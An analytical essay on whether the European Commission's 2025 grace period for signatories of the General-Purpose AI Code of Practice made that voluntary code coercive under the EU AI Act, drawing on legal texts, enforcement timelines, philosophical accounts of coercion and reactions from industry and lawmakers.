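# Whether the Grace Period for Signatories Made the EU's Voluntary AI Code Coercive

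## What the AI Act required and what signing the Code meant

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the European Union. A GPAI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The Code accompanies the AI Act of 2024, a law that binds every company it covers, whether or not the company signs the Code. That same month, the Commission promised signatories lenient treatment until 2 August 2026 and told non-signatories that they might face more requests for information. Critics objected that this made a voluntary document compulsory in practice, while defenders replied that the duties came from the Act,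 not the Code. Who is right depends a good deal on what the Act already contained before the Commission promised anything, and on what "coercive" means.

### Who must comply, and with what

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the person or company that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A provider can be based anywhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

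The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers. It must give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices rightholders use to opt their works out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

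Article 55 adds duties for a much smaller group, the providers of models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the term as covering risks specific to the most capable models that significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

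The Code follows this division, as the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The Transparency chapter provides a form for recording the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter describes practices for managing systemic risk and is relevant only to providers subject to Article 55. A company may sign only some of the chapters. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The training-content summary has its own template, and every provider has to publish a summary, whether or not it signed the Code.

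### What a signature does in law

The Code's legal basis is Article 56, under which the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice and "may invite" all providers to adhere to them. No provision obliges a provider to accept. The Commission must assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, found this Code adequate.

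Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard from the European standards bodies) is published. A provider that meets such a standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies on the points the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption, so the Commission can still find that a company that signed and followed it has not met the Act's requirements.

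A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 55(2) repeats the rule for systemic-risk models. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties, but the legislature gave non-signatories an extra step in proving compliance. A signatory can point to measures that the Commission has already judged adequate, leaving only the question of whether it carries them out. A non-signatory has to explain what it does and then persuade the Commission that this is adequate, a term the Act does not define.

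The rules on fines contain a second preference. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount. The most natural reading is that commitments count in a company's favour, but the wording does not settle this, and a company that publicly made a commitment and then ignored it might find it held against them. The grounds for a fine are infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it wrongly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model, so breaking the Code is not one of them.

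The Act therefore already favoured signatories to some extent a year before the Commission made its offer. This counts against the simplest form of the critics' complaint, that the Commission invented the difference between signatories and non-signatories. But the preference in the Act is narrow. It includes neither a grace period for signatories nor more requests for information for non-signatories, both of which came from the Commission.

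The 2024 text also gave the Commission a stronger option. Under the original Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu still carries, the Commission could approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". It would have done so through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the scrutiny of a committee of member states. The Act did not define "general validity", which could have meant that an approved code became a rule for the whole industry, or only that following it was accepted across the EU as a good way to comply. The weaker reading fits the rest of the text better, because the rule on alternative adequate means applies to companies that stay outside an *approved* code. That rule would make little sense if approval bound them anyway. Still, a company deciding in the summer of 2025 whether to sign could not entirely rule out the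 stronger reading.

That power no longer exists. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union removed it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. They adopted it on 8 July 2026; it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Recital 41 of the Omnibus gives the reason: codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so they do not strictly need approval by implementing act. The same recital clears up an awkwardness that the change would otherwise have left behind. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure has gone, and the recital explains that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (For the parallel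 rule on systemic-risk models it cites Article 54(2), apparently a slip for 55(2).)

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still set binding common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would apply to all providers, including former signatories. The Commission has no ground for using this power as long as the finding of adequacy stands.

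### The timetable

The duties applied a year before the means of enforcing them. Under the amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V of the Act, which contains Articles 53, 55 and 56, applied from 2 August 2025. So did the chapter on penalties, except Article 101, the only article that allows fines on GPAI providers. Provisions without a special date applied from 2 August 2026, including Articles 91 to 93, which contain the Commission's investigative and corrective powers. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's general list of questions on the Act. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change any of these dates.

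The statutory enforcement delay ran for a year from 2 August 2025 and applied to every provider, whether or not it signed the Code. Over the same months, the Commission also gave signatories a grace period, which was a promise about how it would judge them.

The European Commission's consolidated text sets out escalating powers that began in August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which the provider "shall supply". The Commission must mention in its request the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Where that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, or investigate systemic risks, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider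 take measures to comply, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any of these steps, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company.

All three are backed by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 applies this ceiling to every ground it lists. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or EUR 7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

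During the first year, the AI Office could write to a company, invite it to talks and ask it for documents. It could not fine the company for declining, compel access to a model or order changes to one. Christoph describes this as the difference between engaging informally and compelling. The Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that the AI Office spent the year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks about how a provider meets its duties. It calls these talks its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

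A company that flatly refused to talk during that year might have breached the Act. Article 53(3) already required providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission in the exercise of its powers, and Article 53(1) already required them to keep documentation for the AI Office. But the duty to cooperate arguably required little while the Commission's main powers were not yet in force. The Commission could not impose a penalty until 2 August 2026. If an infringement was still going on then, the company could be fined from that day, and Article 101 has no express rule on whether the fine could also reflect the months before. A company that released nothing new after 2 August 2025 had even less to discuss, since the duties would not reach its existing models for two years.

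### Three meanings of "coercive"

"Coercive" has at least three relevant meanings, and the Code could be coercive in one sense but not in another.

The plainest form of coercion is legal compulsion, where refusal is unlawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the state's enforcement of law, by force or by punishing those who break it, among the clearest uses of coercion. A document is compulsory in this sense if a legal rule requires people to accept it and there is a penalty for refusing, which one can check by reading the law.

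Another kind of coercion works through threats and needs no law. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint coerces his victim, while an employer who offers wages for work, on the usual view, does not. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that the vast majority of philosophical accounts since the 1960s follow Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which one agent coerces another by using threats to put pressure on the other's will. Nozick also required that the threat succeed, so a robber whose victim keeps his wallet and walks away has only attempted coercion. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* identifies this condition as one of the most disputed parts of his account.

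Whether someone is made worse off depends on the situation used for comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. Suppose a food inspector visits every restaurant in a town twice a year, and announces that restaurants which join a hygiene scheme will get only one visit. If the others still get two, he has made an offer. If he raises their number to four to push them into the scheme, he has made a threat. The case is harder if the town has never had inspections, because there is no usual number of visits. The only way to tell whether four is worse treatment is then to work out how many visits the inspector would have made without the scheme.

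Nozick's baseline was, roughly, the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that this counts too many proposals as threats. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. Other philosophers use a moral baseline and compare the proposal with what the person had a right to expect. On that test, the inspector's four visits are a threat if he makes them to punish owners for staying out of the scheme, but not if the law lets him visit as often as he needs to and he visits those kitchens more often because he knows less about them. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account is the best known of those that use a moral baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* record that he nevertheless held that several baselines are useful and that the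 choice among them depends on what is at issue.

The remaining meaning involves neither a legal duty nor a threat. A company may refuse a document without penalty and still find that the regulator measures it against that document. In the same way, a court hearing a negligence claim may use a professional guideline to judge whether a doctor's care was competent, even if the doctor never agreed to follow it. The AI Act leaves room for something similar. It doesn't say how to judge whether a non-signatory's alternative means are "adequate", and the Commission has already declared the Code's measures adequate. On Nozick's account this would not be coercion, since nobody need threaten anybody. But it could still leave a company with less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests, if the Commission in practice judged every other method by how far it departed from the Code.

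## The Commission's offer to signatories in July 2025

### How the grace period emerged

The AI Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code, but at the end of June companies still had no final text, although their duties would apply from 2 August. On 27 June, Google's representatives met a member of the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. They asked about grace periods for complying with the Code and with the AI Office's guidelines, since both would come out "only days ahead of their applicability". Kroet (2025) reported the request on 2 July in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* and added, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was considering such a period for companies that signed.

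The plan was probably further along than that. The Commission had briefed the member states on 30 June. The next day, Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex, who had seen a presentation on the Code, reported that signatories would get a grace period "due to delays and technical challenges" (*AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period*, 2025).

On 3 July the heads of more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters the next day, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *ASML, Airbus and Mistral call for postponement of EU AI law* (2025). This contradicted the presentation if taken literally, but Regnier was answering a demand to postpone the law for everybody.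 Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* describes the Commission as refusing a "generalised" grace period, which left room for a selective one.

Bertuzzi told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that the Commission had proposed the grace period to model providers in private meetings and admitted it only after the press revealed it. In *What a grace period for AI companies means*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote on 22 July that the Commission had at first denied the grace period, and that internal documents and private meetings confirmed it was a strategic incentive to sign. Some of the documents he relies on are not public, though Kroet's reporting is consistent with his account. It remains unclear who had the idea first, since Google was asking for something similar before these stories appeared.

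### Why the Commission wanted signatures

Bertuzzi's explanation is mainly political. The mood in Brussels had shifted from pride in regulating technology to worry about falling behind. The Commission needed to show that the Act did not obstruct innovation, and the best evidence would be AI companies signing the Code. Mistral, which had just asked for a two-year delay, announced within days of the Code's publication that it would sign.

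The Commission also faced American pressure. In the spring, the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). That objection would be harder to sustain if the leading American developers signed. Bertuzzi's remarks on staffing suggest a practical reason as well, although he does not draw the connection. The Commission had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and had not yet found a lead scientist. An office that short-staffed would presumably rather check many companies against one document than assess a different method for each.

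Industry groups had asked for more time for everyone. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council who wanted the guidelines to "grant sufficient time for implementation and compliance". The Commission instead promised leniency to signatories. The Code's lateness does not fully explain that choice, because non-signatories also received the guidelines on 18 July and the template for the training-content summary on 24 July, days before the duties applied. A defender can reply that a company outside the Code did not have to implement it and had known its duties under the Act since 2024. That reply is partly fair, but it is weaker for a company that the Commission was also encouraging to compare itself with the Code, measure by measure.

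### Two versions of the promise

The European Commission made its offer in a Q&A on the final Code. It published the two documents together on 10 July, as Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The wording was public by 16 July at the latest, when Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted it and called the offer an informal one-year grace period meant to boost interest.

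The European Commission (2025) also issued a separate, undated Q&A on signing. In it, the Commission calls the Code recent, asks companies to sign before 1 August and refers them to a signatory form. The Commission released that form on 17 July with *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), so the signing Q&A most likely appeared around then, a week after the first Q&A.

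| | Q&A on the final Code | Q&A on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The company does "not fully implement all commitments immediately after signing" | The same |
| The Code | The AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" | The AI Office "will not necessarily" consider this |
| The AI Act | The AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" | No promise |
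| Good faith | The AI Office will consider them to act in good faith | The same |
| Aim of the cooperation | "full compliance" | "adherence to the code" |
| Period | The first year from 2 August 2025, then enforcement with fines | "some time", with no end date |
| Reason | None given | The Code is new, and some measures, such as cybersecurity, take time |

The most important difference is that the signing Q&A leaves out the promise about the AI Act. A company that read only this Q&A would have learned that the Commission would be lenient about the Code's commitments, which carry no fine, but would have found nothing about the Act's duties, which are backed by fines.

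The words "not necessarily" make the offer discretionary, because the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken its commitments. The next sentence makes this less clear, since the AI Office "will" consider signatories "in such cases" to act in good faith. "Such cases" could mean every case of incomplete implementation, or only those in which the AI Office has decided not to find a breach.

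The missing end date could help or harm a signatory. On paper the leniency might outlast August 2026, but it might also end sooner, since the Commission justified it by the Code's recent publication, a reason that grew weaker every month. A company that signs and then does nothing for a year would gain little from either Q&A, because both concern commitments not *fully* implemented *immediately*.

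The evidence that the narrower text was a retreat, perhaps made on legal advice, is thin. The broader promise was still on the Commission's website when the page was last updated, on 20 July 2026, even though the Commission had by then added an answer about a later code on AI-generated content. If officials had wanted to withdraw the words "will not reproach", they had a year in which to delete them. More likely, the two texts coexisted, and a careful lawyer advising a signatory would have relied on the narrower one.

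The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, set out its interpretation of the Act more formally than the Q&A, though neither is binding. The section on enforcement contains no equivalent of the Q&A's good-faith promise. The European Commission (2025) accepts that providers may be unable at first to implement fully the measures in a code "or alternative adequate measures", which covers both signatories and non-signatories. It invites any provider that expects difficulties with a new model to contact the AI Office, and it promises "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. Signatories do get more trust, and enforcement that focuses on whether they follow the Code. In *EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Bristows read the guidelines and the Q&A together as "an informal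 grace period for signatories", but only the Q&A reserves such a period for signatories.

### What the Commission told non-signatories

Kroet (2025) reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, on the day the Code came out, that companies which did not sign would face more scrutiny. The Commission gave details in the signing Q&A. Non-signatories would have to report the measures they had taken to the AI Office. The Commission also expected them to explain how those measures met the Act's requirements, "for instance" through a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. They might also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, at any point in a model's life.

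The guidelines repeat this almost word for word, except that non-signatories "are expected to" demonstrate compliance by other means, where the Q&A uses the stricter "must". The Act's rule on alternative adequate means supports "must", but it does not mention a gap analysis, which the Commission presented only as an example. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs non-signatories to submit their reports through EU SEND, the secure platform that signatories also use to file their safety documents.

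The Commission justified the extra requests by saying it would have "less of an understanding" of how non-signatories complied and would typically need more detail, including about changes to their models. This reason is strongest for systemic-risk models, because a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter sends the AI Office a framework for managing risk and a report on each model, so officials know what to expect and where to look. It is weaker for the Transparency chapter, under which, as Andrews explains, signatories need to hand over the information meant for the AI Office only when asked. From the signature alone, officials know which form the company has promised to fill in, but not its answers.

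This reason also applies less to a non-signatory that files a detailed report and a candid gap analysis. Such a company has already supplied much of what the AI Office lacked, so it ought to face fewer further questions. The Commission said only that non-signatories "may" face more requests, but it did not say that a good report would spare them.

Bertuzzi put the message more bluntly, saying that companies that signed would be on the "good guys list" and those that refused would be making themselves targets. He pointed out that the Commission could send requests from September 2025 and build a case for a full investigation once its powers began. He doubted that it would do so, given its mild record in enforcing its other digital laws.

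### Two providers with the same gap

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a new systemic-risk model in October 2025. Neither has finished the controls meant to stop an employee from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Alder has signed the whole Code, and Birch has signed none of it.

Alder and Birch have the same duties under the Act, including the duty to notify the AI Office of the model, and neither can use the extra time that older models have. The question of whether the missing controls breach the Act is also the same for both. But Alder must also answer for its public commitment about security, which Birch has not made.

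The paperwork differs more, because Alder files the framework and model report that the Code describes, while Birch must write its own account of how it complies. If Birch does the suggested gap analysis, it will list the missing controls itself. Birch is less certain that its work will be accepted, though it may not have more work in total, since it skips the parts of the Code that it considers unnecessary.

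The Commission cannot fine either company until 2 August 2026. The AI Office has promised to presume that Alder is acting in good faith and, in the broader version of the promise, not to reproach it for violating the Act. Birch can ask for help and may well get it, but it has no such promise and may face more questions. The statutory delay in enforcement does not protect either company from lawsuits by others, a risk that Jones Day (2025) pointed out, and the AI Office's promise to Alder would not bind a court hearing such a case.

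If the controls are still missing after 2 August 2026 and the Commission finds intent or negligence, both companies face the same maximum fine. The good-faith promise has expired by then, at least in the version with an end date. Alder may still pay less, because the Commission's guidelines interpret the Act's rule on code commitments as a possible mitigating factor, but only for commitments that a signatory has implemented. Alder could therefore get credit for the rest of its safety work but none for the missing controls. Birch would get no such credit, and it could now be fined for ignoring the requests it receives.

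Whether the Commission could later punish Alder for what it failed to do in the first year depends largely on when Alder closed the gap. Suppose it finished the controls in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fines, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose one, with no exception for conduct before August 2026. That would set the deadline at March 2031, but it doesn't establish that the Commission could fine Alder for this gap at all. No fine was available while the gap existed, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The guidelines also support this reading, since the Commission announces fines there for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. A fine for a gap that Alder had already closed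 therefore looks unlikely, and so does one for Birch.

If Alder leaves the gap open into August, the five years start only when the gap closes, and the harder issue is the amount of the fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, and it might count from October 2025, when the duty began to apply to the model. The promise could then reduce Alder's fine. EU courts protect those who relied on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authority, so Alder, unlike Birch, could argue that "will not reproach" rules out counting the first year against it. The Commission could answer that its assurances were never consistent, because it promised nothing about the Act in its own signing Q&A.

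## The dispute over coercion in summer 2025

### Legal risk in a year without fines

The critics based their case on what might happen to companies that refused to sign, and did not point to any law that obliged companies to do so. In July 2025, the Irish law firm William Fry suggested in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's offer could create a "two-tier system". Signatories would be "shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year, even if non-compliant", while companies outside the Code would "face immediate legal risk". The firm thought this raised questions about whether the Code was voluntary.

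If "legal risk" means a fine from the Commission, the argument fails, because the Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August 2026. Until then, the statutory enforcement delay protected signatories and non-signatories equally. William Fry gives the end of the grace period as 2 August 2025, a year too early, although its own words "for a year" only make sense with the later date. If the earlier date were correct, fines would have been possible within weeks, and only signatories would have had any protection from them.

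Signatories and non-signatories also both risked lawsuits by third parties. Signatories still faced scrutiny, since those that signed the Safety and Security chapter had to report to the AI Office, but the Office treated them more leniently. The Code therefore did create two tiers, but in the first year they differed in how much the Office trusted the companies, so the claim that companies were legally compelled to sign does not hold.

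The firm has a stronger case when it describes the Code as close to a "baseline for proving compliance". This is the weaker sense of coercion, in which a regulator measures companies against a document they never accepted. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, similarly call the Code "technically voluntary" but expect most providers to follow it, partly because other methods may attract more scrutiny. They also point out that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. This second reason has nothing to do with the July offer, since a company that wants to know what its regulator thinks will read the Code closely even without pressure.

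Fear of such a benchmark could also be a reason not to sign. Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, suggests that some companies may have declined to sign because they worried the Code would become a "de facto binding standard". This is a poor reason for a single company, since the Commission can compare its practices with the Code whether or not it signs. It makes more sense for the industry as a whole, because the Commission would find it harder to present the Code as good practice if most leading developers had rejected it.

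### A target on your back

Bertuzzi told Jahangir that refusing to sign meant "putting a target on your back", since the Commission could spend the first year preparing a case. His version of the coercion charge does not depend on fines in that year.

This is a charge of coercion by threat. Bertuzzi's own doubt that the Commission would follow through weakens the charge less than it might seem to. A robber with an unloaded gun still coerces a victim who believes it is loaded, so the charge depends on what companies expected in July 2025. The expectation was circulating by 1 August, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

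The harder problem for the charge of coercion is that some extra scrutiny was already part of the law, because the Commission can hardly assess a non-signatory's alternative means of compliance without asking questions. Calling that scrutiny a threat requires showing that the Commission planned more of it than it needed, or planned it to punish refusal to sign. Bertuzzi's metaphor of a target implies this, but he offered no evidence of such a plan beyond the Commission's obvious wish for signatures.

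That wish also gave companies some power over the Commission. Bertuzzi told Jahangir on 13 July that the Commission would let companies pick individual chapters only as a last resort, since every major developer might then drop the copyright rules. Five days later, MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of chapters. So within a week of the Code's publication, the Commission had made signing less demanding as well as warning about the consequences of refusing.

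In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that the real pressure came from the companies. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on EU policy at the non-profit The Future Society. They thought some people in the EU were judging the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. This is plausible for the drafting period, but after 10 July the text was fixed, and a company that still held out had much less to gain from the threat.

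Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to be tougher than it was. They urged it to adopt the Code without the companies' signatures if necessary, which would make the Code's measures the official way of assessing compliance. They also predicted that American judges would treat a failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence. That prediction is speculative, but it shows how a benchmark could hurt a company without the Commission doing anything.

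The bluntest accusation of coercion came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke on 30 July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that the Europeans had American companies "over the barrel of a gun". He said companies that did not sign the Code would face something more stringent and still undefined, namely the AI Act.

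This gets the law wrong, because the Act applies to signatories too. Signing gave them a year of leniency and an easier way to prove compliance, but no exemption. Kratsios's point about vagueness was better, since the Act does not say what makes alternative means of compliance "adequate". He also said companies sign because they want access to a big market, but access depended on complying with the Act, which a company could do without signing. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a former EU policymaker strongly rebutted Kratsios's assessment.

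The comparison with a gunman also obscures the main disagreement, which is whether the Act is legitimate. A robber has no right to the wallet, whereas the Commission has a legal duty to enforce the Act. Someone who thinks the Act illegitimate, as Kratsios more or less did, will see any enforcement of it as a kind of coercion. That is an objection to the law, and the grace period does little to strengthen it.

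### The complaint that signatories were worse off

On the day the Code came out, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the opposite complaint. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), policy manager Boniface de Champris said that "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". He objected that the Code went beyond the Act in its rules on external evaluations of models and in several copyright measures, including complaint-handling procedures and specific requirements for search engines.

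There is some support for this. Privacy World lists details in the Code that the Act does not expressly require, such as keeping documentation for ten years after a model's release and giving rightsholders a contact point for grievances. Any guide to following a general law adds detail to it, so these measures are not necessarily an overreach. Still, only signatories commit to them.

The complaint that companies were better off outside the Code and the charge that they were coerced into it could both be true if they are about different costs. Suppose the Code's additional measures would cost a company EUR 5 million a year, while proving compliance in its own way would cost EUR 2 million. The company would stay out. Then the Commission announces closer scrutiny of non-signatories, which the company expects to cost it another EUR 4 million. Staying out now costs EUR 6 million, so the company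 signs.

In that case de Champris is right about the burden of the Code's measures, and the critics are right that the Commission's announcement changed the decision. His complaint would make their charge more serious, because a company needs pressure only to sign something it does not want to sign. Whether that pressure was a threat would still depend on how much of the EUR 4 million came from scrutiny that the Act called for anyway.

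The claims do conflict if CCIA Europe meant that signatories were worse off overall, after counting the leniency and the scrutiny. In that case, the Commission's incentives were too weak to change a rational company's mind. The narrower reading is more likely, because the statement mentions neither the grace period nor the extra requests, and all its examples concern the Code's content. CCIA Europe also said that key measures burden "potential signatories", which fits a group still bargaining over the terms.

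### The defence and its awkward sentence

*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) set out the main defence hours before the Code was published. Laura Caroli had worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in drafting the Code. Caroli and Uuk wrote that the rules that would apply from August were Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that the Code "merely supports companies". Providers had known the date since 2024. Those with their own compliance processes could decline to sign and would "just have to demonstrate" compliance to the regulators, through a dialogue before any investigation.

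This correctly answers the claim of legal compulsion but doesn't fully answer the claim about threats, because a regulator can enforce a valid law in a way that punishes those who stay out of a voluntary scheme.

Caroli and Uuk then supported the critics' point by writing that "threatening not to sign the Code" would "ultimately harm a company, as it erodes trust with regulators". They may have meant only companies that used their signatures as a bargaining chip, not those that quietly chose another method. Still, if the Code is only an aid, it is not obvious why declining it should harm a company. Caroli and Uuk did not work for the AI Office, so they were arguably warning companies rather than threatening them. But if their warning was accurate, companies had a reason to sign that did not come from the Act.

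Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told Caroli in an interview on 28 August that there was no obligation to follow the Code and that it worked for her staff "like a checklist" (CSIS, *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, 2025). She said that officials would have to ask more questions about other methods because they were harder to check, but that this was "not anything particularly unfriendly".

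The checklist argument is good, and questions asked for that reason are not a threat. But Caroli also asked whether signatories would enjoy more trust, and Sioli replied that those who sign "are demonstrating willingness to show compliance". This is a judgement about a company's attitude, which seems fair for a company that ignores its duties but less fair for one that meets them by a route the Act expressly allows. Sioli did not say that the AI Office would distrust non-signatories, and her remarks are too brief to show how much weight the office gave to attitude.

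### Those who thought industry had won

Many members of the European Parliament and civil-society groups thought the Commission had been too soft. On 9 July, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported written questions in which a cross-party group deplored late changes that removed provisions on public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risk. One of its members, Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Andrews that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". He and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on the Parliament's working group on the Act, later accepted the text as a "compromise that retains core protections", as MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) quoted them. CADE's *European Parliament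 working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reported that they called on all providers to sign it in full.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the Safety and Security chapter, complained about the drafting process. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* describes a final stage of closed workshops with model providers and concludes that the Code relies heavily on what the industry was already doing. The human-rights group WITNESS was more positive and urged developers to adhere to the Code.

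These objections and appeals concerned the Code's content and the way it was written, not the grace period. This is a little surprising, since people who feared weak enforcement would seem to have an obvious reason to object to a promise not to reproach companies for breaking the law. Benifei did call for "real consequences for non-compliance", which is hard to reconcile with such a promise, but he did not connect the two. ALLAI came closest to doing so. It told readers that signatories would probably face fewer audits and simpler information requests, while non-signatories could expect more scrutiny and paperwork, but it listed this as an advantage of signing and did not object. Perhaps these groups cared more about getting companies to sign than about the leniency offered in return. If so, nobody with influence in Brussels had much reason to speak for companies that did not sign.

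### What the companies did

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. OpenAI followed on 11 July, on condition that the AI Board approved the text, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, devotes more space to business than to compliance. It announces a European programme covering data centres, education and work with governments, and mentions that OpenAI wanted to join consortiums for the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres. These ambitions gave OpenAI good reasons to please the Commission that were unrelated to information requests.

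Anthropic announced that it intended to sign because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also noted that the Code's safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. OpenAI made a similar point about its Preparedness Framework. The safety chapter largely formalised what both companies already did, so they may have needed little persuading. Microsoft did later sign, but on 18 July its president, Brad Smith, was less definite. "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents," he said, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), and he welcomed direct engagement from the AI Office.

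In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 July, Google said it would sign despite its concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. It signed in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google could have left out the Copyright chapter, as xAI did a day later when it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

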